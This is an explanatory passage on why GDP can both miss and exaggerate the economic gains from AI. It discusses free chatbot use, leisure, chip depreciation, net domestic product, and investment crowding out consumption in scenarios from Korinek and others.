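GDP can also miss benefits, especially when a service is free. Suppose someone asks a free chatbot for tax advice instead of paying an accountant $300, and spends the $300 on a weekend away. GDP may not change, although this person now has both the advice and the weekend. Korinek and colleagues likewise give no value to AI that people use at home. GDP leaves out free time too. If AI workers did everything and people stopped working, the table would show no gain, but anyone who still had an income might enjoy the leisure. Others would miss their jobs, since people also work to be creative and to learn, as Thompson and colleagues point out.

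GDP exaggerates the gain in other ways. It is "gross" because it doesn't subtract the wear of buildings and equipment. The chips that AI workers run on may last only three years. An AI worker that adds $66,700 a year adds $200,000 over that time. If its chips cost $150,000, they lose $50,000 of value a year, and the country is only $16,700 a year better off. If they cost $250,000, GDP per person rises while the country gets poorer. No company would knowingly make that investment, but many could if they all overestimated demand for AI.

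*Net domestic product* subtracts this wear. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock is 56 percent larger than without AI, so replacing worn-out capital takes more of each year's output. If 5 percent of capital wears out each year, the 32 percent gain in GDP becomes a gain of about 27 percent in net domestic product. The gain would be smaller still if much of the new capital were chips, which wear out faster.

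GDP also counts a new data centre just as it counts a meal or a haircut, although people can't consume a data centre. In Korinek and Suh's fast scenario, investment eventually rises from about a quarter of output to 56 percent, which leaves 44 percent for consumption instead of 75. If the change came all at once, consumption would fall by about 40 percent. Even with output growing at 18 percent a year, it would take just over three years to recover.
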